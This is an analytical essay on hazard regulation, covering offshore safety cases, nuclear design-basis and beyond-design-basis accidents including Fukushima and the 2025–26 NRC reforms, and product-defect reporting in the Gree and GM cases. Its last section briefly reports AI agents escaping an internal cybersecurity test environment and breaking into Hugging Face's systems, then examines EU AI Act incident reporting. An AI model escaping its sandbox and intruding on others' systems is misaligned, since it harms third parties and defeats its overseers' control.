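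HSE did sometimes use its power to refuse a safety case to press for changes. By March 1995 it had sent operators 13 notices about problems they had to fix before it would accept a case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. One owner withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. The operator of a floating platform replaced six mooring lines. But recent enforcement figures give Woolfson some support. Moore reports that inspectors found 616 breaches in 2024, issued 23 formal notices and prosecuted nobody, although cooperation might explain some of this restraint.

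The most damaging criticism of safety cases came from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped during or after mid-air refueling and touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review of 2009, concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and left many of the hazards unresolved.

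The Nimrod had no outside regulator like HSE, since the ministry was both the customer and the approver of the safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that authors would start by thinking about what could go wrong.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that requiring people to make the case that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try instead to show how the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

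Defenders reply that a good safety case already starts with a search for hazards, and that some newer methods require authors to list and answer the strongest objections to their own argument. An independent reviewer can also correct for bias. HSE's 588 notices are evidence that reviewers find problems, but also that operators had left many problems unfixed before review.

In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), Thompson and Taylor, two safety consultants who write safety cases, describe documents of 800 to 1,000 pages that few offshore workers could use. They think operators once used the safety case to challenge their own designs and now increasingly use it to satisfy the regulator. They would keep the regime but give workers a much shorter version of the safety case.

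Critics also cite Montara, an Australian well in the Timor Sea that blew out in August 2009, even though Australia had required offshore safety cases since the 1990s. The well leaked for about ten weeks, and all 69 workers escaped. The official inquiry found that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed and that the operator had never installed one of the backup caps.

The Montara blowout is a poor test of safety cases because the national regulator that assessed them had no authority over the integrity of wells. A Northern Territory department had that authority, and the inquiry found that it had approved the operator's plans with little scrutiny. In 2011, less than two years after the blowout, Australia extended the national regulator's authority to wells.

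### Evidence on unforeseen hazards

Leaks, bad cement and poorly isolated equipment were familiar dangers before offshore safety cases were introduced. A safety-case regime could reduce these dangers by making companies more diligent, even if it were no better than a hazard list for finding new ones.

Direct evidence about finding new hazards is mostly anecdotal. Some managers told the Aberdeen researchers that calculating risks had helped them identify "previously unknown risks", but HSE did not report how many or how serious they were. By contrast, the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did not identify the danger of having the hot pipe and the air-to-air refueling equipment together. Engineers had installed the two at different times, and the safety case was the best chance to notice the danger.

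The closest thing to a test of goal-based regulation took place in American waters. When companies began producing oil from deep water there, the US government had no rules or standards for it. From 1995 it required each operator to submit a plan that analyzed the risks of its design and explained the barriers against them, much like a safety case. By 2013 it had approved 1,271 plans for 410 projects. According to the National Academies, one person had died, in a crane accident, and there had been no significant spills.

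The record of 410 projects without a disaster is encouraging because operators had to work out the hazards without a list. But these plans covered production, so the count leaves out exploration wells such as Macondo. The record is also statistically compatible with a true disaster rate as high as about 0.7 percent per project, or one in 140. No operator produced oil from deep water without a plan, so nobody can say how many accidents the plans prevented.

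Regulators could get better evidence by checking every serious accident or leak against the installation's safety case. If the case had described the hazard, the operator probably failed to maintain the precautions against it; otherwise, the operator had failed to identify it. HSE's quarterly figures give the size and severity of each release, but not whether the operator had anticipated it.

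## How does nuclear regulation handle accidents outside the design basis?

British offshore operators must work out for themselves which major accidents could happen on their installations. American nuclear regulation started with the regulator choosing a set of accidents, and a company had to show that its plant could withstand each of them without an unacceptable release of radiation. Together, these design-basis accidents work much like a hazard list made up of events. A beyond-design-basis event is a possible accident that designers could leave out, usually because it was judged too unlikely.

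The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over civilian nuclear regulation in the United States in 1975, has repeatedly had to add requirements for events outside the original design basis.

### Loss of coolant

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the products of fission go on decaying. At first this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power, enough to melt the fuel if nothing cools it. Most reactors use water as the coolant, so the classic design-basis accident is a broken pipe that lets the water out. The traditional analysis makes these assumptions:

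1. The largest cooling pipe snaps all at once, and water pours out of both ends.
2. The reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power, its fuel gives off 20 percent more decay heat than the standard estimate, and the plant has lost electricity from the grid.
3. One piece of safety equipment also fails, whichever failure would do the most harm. This is the single-failure criterion. If two diesel generators each power one set of emergency pumps, the analyst assumes that one generator does not start and that the other set of pumps must cope alone.

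The company then calculates how hot the fuel would get and compares the result with fixed limits. The metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, may not exceed 2,200°F, and oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of their thickness at any point. Since 1988 companies have also been able to use realistic calculations if they account for their uncertainty.

The temperature and oxidation limits are proxies for keeping the fuel intact enough for water to cool it. A petition to the NRC proposed replacing them with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1 percent for a small break and 10 percent for a large one.

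Pessimistic assumptions give some protection against accidents nobody has analyzed, since pumps that can handle the largest pipe break can usually handle smaller ones. But the single-failure criterion requires designers to assume only one extra failure, even if two together are fairly likely. It also does not cover operators who switch off working pumps.

### The maximum credible accident

The idea of a design basis grew out of decisions about where to put reactors. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, relied largely on distance from cities to protect the public. As companies asked to build closer to their customers, it relied more on strong containment buildings. An applicant had to identify the "maximum credible accident", the worst that could believably happen, and show that people outside the site boundary would not receive too high a dose. A 1962 regulation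 set the limit at 25 rem to the whole body for someone who stayed at the boundary for two hours.

The word "credible" excluded some very severe accidents. A 1957 government study estimated that a very large release from a reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people, but the Atomic Energy Commission considered such a release extremely unlikely because the containment would also have to fail.

By the mid-1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, and advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission realized that a melted core might break through the containment, so the containment could no longer be relied on if the cooling failed. The commission responded mainly by demanding better emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. It did not require containments that could survive a complete meltdown. A broader set of design-basis accidents gradually replaced the single worst one.

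### Defense in depth

Engineers supplemented the accident list with successive layers of protection, an arrangement called defense in depth. Ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material, cladding seals the pellets, thick steel holds the cooling water, and the containment encloses all of these. Evacuation plans offer some protection if every barrier fails. These layers can help protect against accidents missing from the list because a barrier can work whatever caused the previous one to fail.

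The layers help much less if one event can disable several of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two emergency generators fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 50 × 50 = 2,500 attempts. Now suppose that 5 percent of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. These shared failures happen once in 1,000 attempts, and adding the independent ones brings the total to about once in 735. A third generator using the same fuel would only reduce this to about once in 1,000, because the shared cause would disable it too.

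In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material sealing a cable passage. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems on one reactor. Operators kept the core covered with a pump that was not part of those systems.

### Calculating what could go wrong

Later that year the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study, which examined two American plants. For an initiating event, such as a leak, the analysts drew a branching diagram of the accidents that could follow, depending on whether each safety system worked or failed. They traced each system's failure back to faulty parts and human mistakes, estimated how often these happened, and multiplied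 the probabilities along each branch.

Multiplying how often an accident starts by how often the safety response then fails can change which accidents look important. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. This would melt the core once in 10 million years. A small leak might happen once in 500 years, with operators and equipment failing to replace the lost water one time in 200. That would melt the core once in 100,000 years, which is 100 times as often as the large break, even though the large break is more violent.

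The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, loss of power and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that licensing had focused on. It estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

Such a calculation includes only the accident sequences that analysts thought of. It also needs failure rates, which can be little more than guesses for rare events. It handles failures with a shared cause and unexpected human decisions poorly. In 1978, reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979.

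By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, fewer than one would have been expected, but five large reactors had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is imperfect because the study covered only two American plants and the Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, but it suggests that small calculated probabilities deserve some suspicion.

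### Three Mile Island and the rules that followed

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators cut back the emergency pumps because another instrument appeared to show too much water in the cooling system. Water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and about half the core melted. The containment held nearly all the radioactive material.

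A valve had stuck in a similar way at an Ohio plant in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut back emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that operators needed better instructions. The company did not pass on the warning in time, although federal law already required suppliers to report serious defects in nuclear components.

The NRC sent instructions to similar plants within days and adopted a broad plan of improvements in 1980. Plants had to install better instruments, improve training, and write emergency procedures based on symptoms, such as an overheating core. Under the old procedures, operators first had to work out which accident they were having, which was hard if it was a combination of events nobody had written down.

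Two later rules addressed failures that the original design basis had excluded as too unlikely. One of them covers the failure of automatic shutdown. In 1969 a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee warned that a single shared fault could stop control rods from shutting a reactor down during an ordinary disturbance. In 1980, 76 of 185 rods failed to go in fully during a shutdown at Browns Ferry, and in 1983 automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey. In 1984, fifteen years after the warning, the NRC required backup equipment that does not depend on the normal shutdown system. Until then, plants relied on that system and on operators pressing a button in time.

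The other rule, from 1988, covered station blackouts, in which a plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators. The Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to this risk thirteen years earlier. Each plant now had to be able to withstand a blackout for a set period, usually four or eight hours, depending on how reliable its generators and the local grid were. The rule assumed that power would be back by then.

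About five months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered existing plants to plan for fires or explosions that destroyed large areas of the site. It did not require designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner until 2009. Until then, new designs depended on the strength of ordinary containments and on tighter airline security. The assessment covers cooling of the core and spent fuel as well as the containment and spent fuel pool, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026).

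### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan received its first permit in 1966. Its designers assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 meters, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to 5.7 meters and then to 6.1. The ground around the four oldest reactors stood 10 meters above the sea.

In 2002 a government earthquake panel warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off northeastern Japan. TEPCO engineers applied that forecast to Fukushima in 2008 and calculated a flood as high as 15.7 meters. Geologists had also found sand left far inland by a tsunami in 869, and one of them raised the subject at a government review in 2009. TEPCO's managers doubted the forecast and asked an engineering society to study it, but did not build new defenses in the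 meantime. The company reported the 15.7-meter result to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011.

Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started as designed. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami that the NRC (2019) put at more than 14 meters flooded the site. Of the 13 emergency generators, only one, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. The water also ruined switchgear and the pumps that carried heat to the sea, so working generators alone would not have been enough.

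Units 1 and 2 also lost most of their battery power, which cut off their instruments and many controls. Workers collected car batteries to power the instruments. Unit 3 kept some battery power for more than a day. All three cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. The generator at Unit 6 also supplied Unit 5, and both reactors avoided serious damage.

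Japanese guidance did not require designers to consider a long loss of all AC power, because the power lines or generators were expected to be repaired. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, grid power took about nine days to reach the first damaged units. The assumed tsunami height was too low, but a plant with a way to cool its fuel without electricity could have survived despite that error.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and faced a tsunami of about 13 meters, but it shut down safely. Its owner had built it on ground nearly 15 meters high, partly because of the region's history of tsunamis. This is good evidence that a careful company could have protected Fukushima, but Japanese courts have disagreed about what TEPCO's executives should have foreseen. A Tokyo court held four of them liable for about ¥13 trillion in 2022, and a higher court reversed that ruling in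 2025.

### Equipment for an accident with any cause

An NRC task force concluded in July 2011 that American plants posed no imminent risk, but recommended explicit requirements for beyond-design-basis events. On March 12, 2012, a year after the tsunami, the NRC ordered every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool and protect its containment indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power sources. Until then, American plants had the four- or eight-hour blackout plans and some portable pumps from measures adopted after September 11.

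Companies responded with a program called FLEX. A plant first uses installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally bring in more from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix. Operators can use a portable pump to replace one that was destroyed by a flood or that failed for a reason nobody had foreseen. They don't need to know the cause, provided that the portable pump and its connections have survived.

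The NRC turned the order into a permanent regulation, 10 CFR 50.155, in August 2019, more than eight years after the disaster. By then the plants had done nearly all the work, so the agency expected the regulation to cost only about $110,000 per site.

The main dispute was over what the portable equipment had to survive. In 2012 the NRC had also asked plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods. Many found flood levels higher than those in their original designs. The staff's draft regulation would have made operators account for the new figures when protecting their equipment, but the commissioners removed this requirement by a 3–2 vote in January 2019.

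The majority argued that the staff had not justified such a requirement for every plant. NRC rules generally allow a new requirement for an existing plant only if it is necessary for adequate protection or brings a substantial safety benefit worth the cost. The agency was already reviewing the recalculated hazards and could order changes at any site that needed them. Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would be free to prepare only for hazards that engineers had calculated decades earlier, which he thought ignored the central lesson of Fukushima.

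The majority reasonably argued against treating every site alike, since flood risk varies a great deal. But TEPCO had already recalculated its tsunami estimate and was not required to act on the result. Under the site-by-site approach, a plant operator would be required to act on such a result only if the NRC chose to issue an order.

### Design extension conditions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that publishes safety standards, made a more general change in 2012. Its standard for new reactors requires designers to consider "design extension conditions", which are accidents worse than the design basis that the plant must still keep within acceptable limits. Some involve several equipment failures without serious fuel damage, and others involve a melted core. Designers may use more realistic, less pessimistic assumptions for these accidents than for design-basis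 accidents.

A total loss of AC power, for example, can be a design extension condition from the start. The United States had to add a separate rule for it in 1988 and more requirements after Fukushima. The IAEA standard also calls for designers to "practically eliminate" accidents that would cause a large or early release, by making them physically impossible or showing with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely.

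Designers still have to decide which design extension conditions to analyze, which produces a second, longer list. The requirement to plan for a melted core partly makes up for omissions from that list, because a containment that can withstand a melted core will offer some protection whatever started the accident. IAEA standards do not bind the United States, although many countries have adopted similar requirements.

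### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the NRC has been reducing its requirements under two executive orders from President Trump. Executive Order 14270 told energy agencies to put expiry dates on some regulations, and Executive Order 14300 called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. Some of the changes were final by early December 2026, but the largest apparently were not:

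| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expiry date for the aircraft rule | Final in April; the aircraft rule remains in force until at least April 8, 2027 |
| Use of test data from Energy Department and military reactors | Announced as final in October |
| Narrower role for the outside safety committee | Announced as a direct final rule in November |
| New thresholds for credible accidents | Proposed in July; final version planned for December |
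| Removal of the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | Proposed in July |

In an October 22 announcement, the NRC called its rule on test data the first major reactor change completed under Executive Order 14300 (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026).

The NRC first tried to put an expiry date on the aircraft rule in December 2025, but withdrew that part after six critical public comments. It adopted the date anyway in *The Sunset Rule* (2026). Before the aircraft rule expires, the NRC must invite comments on the rule's costs and benefits, and can then extend it by up to five years.

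Critics argued that 10 CFR 50.155 cannot replace the aircraft rule because it covers the response to a crash, while the aircraft rule requires designers to build in protection. The NRC partly agreed, but replied that the aircraft rule had never been necessary for adequate protection and that applicants must still consider aircraft accidents when they choose a site. The NRC also expects the aircraft rule to cost more than the 2009 estimate, which assumed large reactors with strong containments. Some new designs may have no comparable building and would need extra protection. The lack of such a building is also a reason to have the rule, though the NRC thinks smaller sites and passive safety features at least partly make up for that.

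The policy on expiry dates could eventually matter more than the aircraft rule. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reports that all future NRC regulations will expire within five years unless the agency extends them. A requirement adopted after the next accident could therefore lapse as people forget the accident.

The proposal on radiation doses would remove American facilities' general duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the fixed limits. ALARA is related to Britain's ALARP principle. The public limit of 100 millirem a year would stay, and workplaces would have to take more precautions as workers' doses approached the separate limits for workers. In Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh objects that ALARA creates an "open ended" expectation, so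 reactor designers cannot tell how much shielding will be enough.

The industry's trade association expects plants to keep reducing doses anyway, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Plants have a financial reason to do so because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned that parts of the proposal could in some cases allow higher doses that are still below the cap. The change mostly concerns routine exposure, so it would not directly alter which accidents a plant must withstand.

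### What counts as credible?

The proposed licensing rule would change that directly. It is just over 550 pages long, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and the NRC estimates it would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. In the NRC's announcement (2026), Nieh described it as removing "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

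Draft guidance would sort initiating events by how often they are likely to happen at one reactor. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside experts, sets out the categories:

| Chance per year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design-basis event | Traditional conservative methods |
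| At least 1 in 1 million, but below 1 in 10,000 | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic methods, with attention to uncertainty |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

The frequency used is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range. If the best estimate for an event is 1 in 2 million but the upper end is 1 in 400,000, the designer must still analyze it. Station blackout and failure to shut down would also stay in the analysis, whatever their calculated frequency.

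In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC argues that the traditional accident list was written for large water-cooled reactors and can fit new designs poorly. A reactor cooled by molten salt can fail in different ways, so asking its designer to identify and rank them makes more sense than starting from a list of pipe breaks. The agency acknowledges that the new definitions could exclude some events as non-credible.

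A frequency threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to apply it. Some geological evidence suggested that large tsunamis reached the Fukushima coast every 500 to 1,000 years, which would place them in the design basis under these thresholds. An analyst who relied only on records from the last few centuries could have estimated a much lower frequency.

Whether an event counts as credible also depends on how analysts group events. An event with a yearly chance of 4 in a million counts, but if an analyst splits it into five equally likely versions, each has a chance of 0.8 in a million and all five fall below the cutoff. The draft guidance covers how to group events, which should limit such splitting. Even without manipulation, a hundred separate events just below the cutoff would together have a yearly chance of nearly 1 in 10,000.

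The advisory committee supported the approach but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities. It suggested considering the consequences of an event as well as its frequency. It pointed out that the rules on blackout and failure to shut down came from experience with water-cooled reactors, so they may not cover the weaknesses of new designs with little operating history. It recommended a separate check on defense in depth for some of these designs.

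The NRC has since moved to narrow the committee's work to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. First-of-a-kind designs would remain within its scope, but someone will have to recognize an issue as novel before the committee reviews it.

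A separate proposal for very small reactors brings back the maximum credible accident. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explains that designers could analyze either a deliberately extreme hypothetical accident or a credible one without physically unrealistic assumptions. The NRC would also limit each reactor to 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. This would restrict how much radioactive material could escape and how much decay heat the plant must remove, even in an accident that the designer had wrongly dismissed. The agency has asked whether it should replace the limit with a performance-based test.

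## What must a company do when it finds a hazard after sale?

Many safety laws require a company that learns of a danger in its product to tell a regulator, because users find out what actually goes wrong once the product is on sale. Before then, manufacturers have to guess, much as designers of nuclear plants decide in advance which accidents are credible.

A reporting duty can catch a hazard that nobody foresaw, because evidence of danger triggers the duty even if the company does not know the cause. Sales also reveal rare faults that testing misses. Suppose one heater in 100,000 has a fault that will start a fire. A manufacturer that tests 1,000 heaters has about a 1 percent chance of finding a faulty one, but if it sells 2 million, about 20 will catch fire. However, customers may discover the fault when their heater catches fire, and some other owners will never hear about the recall.

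### Section 15(b)

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act is one of the broadest reporting duties. It applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. They must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product they have sold:

- breaks a safety rule, or a voluntary standard that the commission has formally relied on;
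- contains a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public;
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

A product can be defective without breaking any rule. CPSC's interpretation of the law (2019) gives the example of a kite made of material that conducts electricity, which could electrocute someone if it touched a power line. The kite is defective even if the factory made it exactly as designed. A knife is not defective just because it is sharp, since a blunt one would be useless. Complying with a mandatory standard does not excuse a company from reporting a defect. Under OSHA's rules, by contrast, an employer that meets a specific standard has usually satisfied the general duty too.

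A company can be required to report a hazard before anyone is hurt. A test result, a complaint or an expert's report can be enough, and the company may deny in its report that the product is dangerous. CPSC's current guidance for businesses is to report "when in doubt."

The commission's rules also set a timetable, which excludes weekends and holidays:

1. Information should take no more than five days to get from an employee who can see its significance to the person responsible for reporting.
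2. If it is unclear whether the company has to report, it may investigate for up to 10 days, or longer if it can justify the delay.
3. Once the information reasonably points to a reportable danger, the company has 24 hours.

A company that used all of this time would report after 16 working days, or a little over three weeks. The 24-hour period can start before the investigation ends.

The commission assumes that a company knows whatever it would have learned by investigating complaints with reasonable care, so ignoring them is no defense. But section 15(b) mostly concerns information that reaches the company, and does not require new research on how its product might hurt people.

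The commission cannot disclose a report to the public unless it files a formal complaint about the product, agrees on a remedy with the company, publishes a finding that public health or safety requires disclosure, or has the company's consent. It generally cannot tell other companies either, so a competitor that uses the same faulty part may not find out. This secrecy probably encourages companies to report early, since many reports lead to no corrective action and publicity could ruin a safe product. But people may keep using a product while the government investigates it.

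Since January 2022, the maximum civil penalty has been $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). The U.S. Code requires an inflation adjustment every five years, and the next was due by December 1, 2026. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues that for a multibillion-dollar company such a sum is "simply the cost of doing business." Peter Feldman, now the commission's acting chairman, worried in 2021 that the limits were too low for large online retailers. The Office of Senator Peter Welch argues for a bill with larger penalties in its *CAP Act One Pager* (2026). Willful failure to report can also be a crime.

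### Duties in other industries

Other reporting laws differ mainly in how sure the company must be and how long it can take to decide:

| Products | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (US) | The manufacturer decides that a defect affects safety | 5 working days |
| Medical devices (US) | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that probably would if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
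| Nuclear components (US, 10 CFR Part 21) | A defect could create a substantial safety hazard | Normally 60 days to evaluate it, 5 working days to inform a senior officer, then 2 days to notify the NRC |
| Chemicals (US, TSCA section 8(e)) | Information reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk | "Immediately", which EPA generally takes to mean 30 days, or 24 hours for emergency contamination |
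| Consumer products (EU Regulation 2023/988) | The manufacturer has reason to believe a product is dangerous, or learns that it caused a serious accident | Immediately for a dangerous product, without undue delay for an accident |

All of these laws can require a report before anyone is hurt. The vehicle deadline is short, but it starts only once the manufacturer decides it has a safety defect, which can take months. Congress partly addressed this delay in the TREAD Act of 2000, which requires manufacturers to send the government regular data on complaints, warranty claims, injuries and deaths, whether or not they think anything is wrong.

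The chemical law seems well suited to the kind of hazard that the general duty clause misses, one known to a single company but not to the rest of its industry. In 2005 DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty to settle claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. But a broad duty can still miss hazards if the law excludes some products. This law excludes chemicals made for use in food, so it probably would not have required a report of the unpublished rat study of diacetyl, the butter flavoring that later injured popcorn workers.

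### Gree knew and delayed

Between 2007 and 2013, three related companies sold more than two million Gree dehumidifiers in the United States. According to *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, the companies later admitted that their employees, including senior executives, learned in September 2012 that the machines could overheat and catch fire and that customers had reported fires. The companies also admitted that these employees knew they had to tell the commission.

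The commission's rules required Gree to report by late October at the latest. It reported the fires about six months late and the defects about nine months late. Gree USA kept selling the machines for at least six months, and the recall came almost a year after the companies learned of the danger. According to Feldman's (2023) *Statement of Commissioner Peter A Feldman on Guilty Verdicts Against Gree Executives*, the machines carried false marks certifying that they met safety standards. The recall notices covered a larger group of Gree dehumidifiers and linked that group to more than 450 fires.

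Gree first paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million, less than $8 for each machine. Refunding a customer would presumably have cost much more, so the penalty alone gave the company little reason to act quickly. Prosecutors later brought criminal charges, and the total rose to $91 million, including the civil penalty. In November 2023 a jury convicted two executives of Gree USA of conspiracy and failure to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. They were sentenced to 38 and 40 months in prison, according to *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*. They were the first executives to face criminal charges for failing to report under the act.

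The threat of prison is probably a stronger deterrent than a capped fine, although these prison sentences came in 2025, more than twelve years after the executives should have reported. The wording of section 15(b) worked well, covering the fires without requiring anyone to show which component was at fault. But customers were unprotected because the people with the information chose to keep it from the commission.

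### General Motors and the missed signals

In the General Motors (GM) case, the regulator had much of the information years before the recall. In the early 2000s, GM began fitting several small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and power steering, and could also stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) puts the toll at 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries.

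GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the ignition switch did not meet the company's specifications. When drivers complained of stalling in 2004 and 2005, GM decided the stalling was not a safety problem and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car. It sent dealers advice on how to reduce the risk of the switch moving.

By spring 2012, GM investigators, some supervisors and company lawyers knew that the switch could disable airbags. GM told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about 20 months later, in February 2014, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum civil penalty, for missing the five-day deadline. GM also forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal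 case.

NHTSA could have discovered the defect much earlier. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that the agency had received relevant data as early as 2003. By February 2014 it had 9,266 complaints about the affected models, and GM had submitted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. Many of these presumably concerned other problems, and the auditors already knew what to look for. But some described the defect precisely. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times after a knee hit the keys, and NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches.

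GM's reports were just as scattered. It filed one employee's account of a knee hitting the keys in the engine cooling category, a similar account in electrical problems, and a bulletin about the switch in steering. NHTSA gave manufacturers 24 broad codes for vehicles that may have more than 15,000 components. The law's duty to report was broad, but the reports went into a fixed list of categories, which made it harder to notice a defect that linked the ignition, the engine and the airbags.

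In 2007, NHTSA had its best chance to connect the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch to airbags that failed to inflate. A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash found five complaints on the agency's public website about Cobalt ignition switches turning off while the car was moving. The trooper's report concluded that the switch had probably kept the airbags from inflating. GM sent the report to NHTSA that June, and two employees there reviewed it, but neither recorded the connection. At the time, NHTSA staff were unsure when the airbags were supposed to inflate.

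That November the agency considered investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion, but decided not to and did not record why. The employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

At the time of the audit, one person did the first review of every consumer complaint, about 330 a day, and spent roughly half the day on other work. That left about four hours, or 44 seconds per complaint. In the decade before the recall, drivers had little protection beyond any advice their dealers passed on.

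### Can early-warning data predict recalls?

Little good evidence exists on how well early-warning data predict recalls. In 2008 the Volpe Center, a federal transportation research institute, published a review of NHTSA's statistical tests, but the review was too limited in scope to reach a conclusion. Experts consulted by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General thought using several tests was sensible. They mainly criticized NHTSA for not working out what the results would look like if no vehicle had a defect, which left it unable to tell a warning from chance variation.

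Suppose NHTSA tests 1,000 combinations of car model and component, and 10 have a safety defect. If the test detects 80 percent of the defects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990 combinations, it will flag 8 real defects and about 50 combinations without one, so only about one warning in seven will be correct. Investigators may start to ignore its warnings, even though it finds most defects.

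NHTSA had checked only one of its tests for complaint and claims data against data not used to build it, and only when it introduced the test. Many recalls happen without a jump in complaints, and many jumps never lead to one. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of a test's success, because a correct warning counts as a false alarm if nobody acts on it. Outside researchers have trouble doing better because NHTSA keeps warranty data and field reports confidential.

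After reviewing the GM case, the Department of Transportation announced plans to audit carmakers, improve its data analysis and encourage staff to question assumptions.

### Reporting AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped the environment of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and told the AI Office, the European regulator for advanced AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, uses the case to show that the European reporting duty is less clear than it looks.

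The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and later applied it to general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not count.

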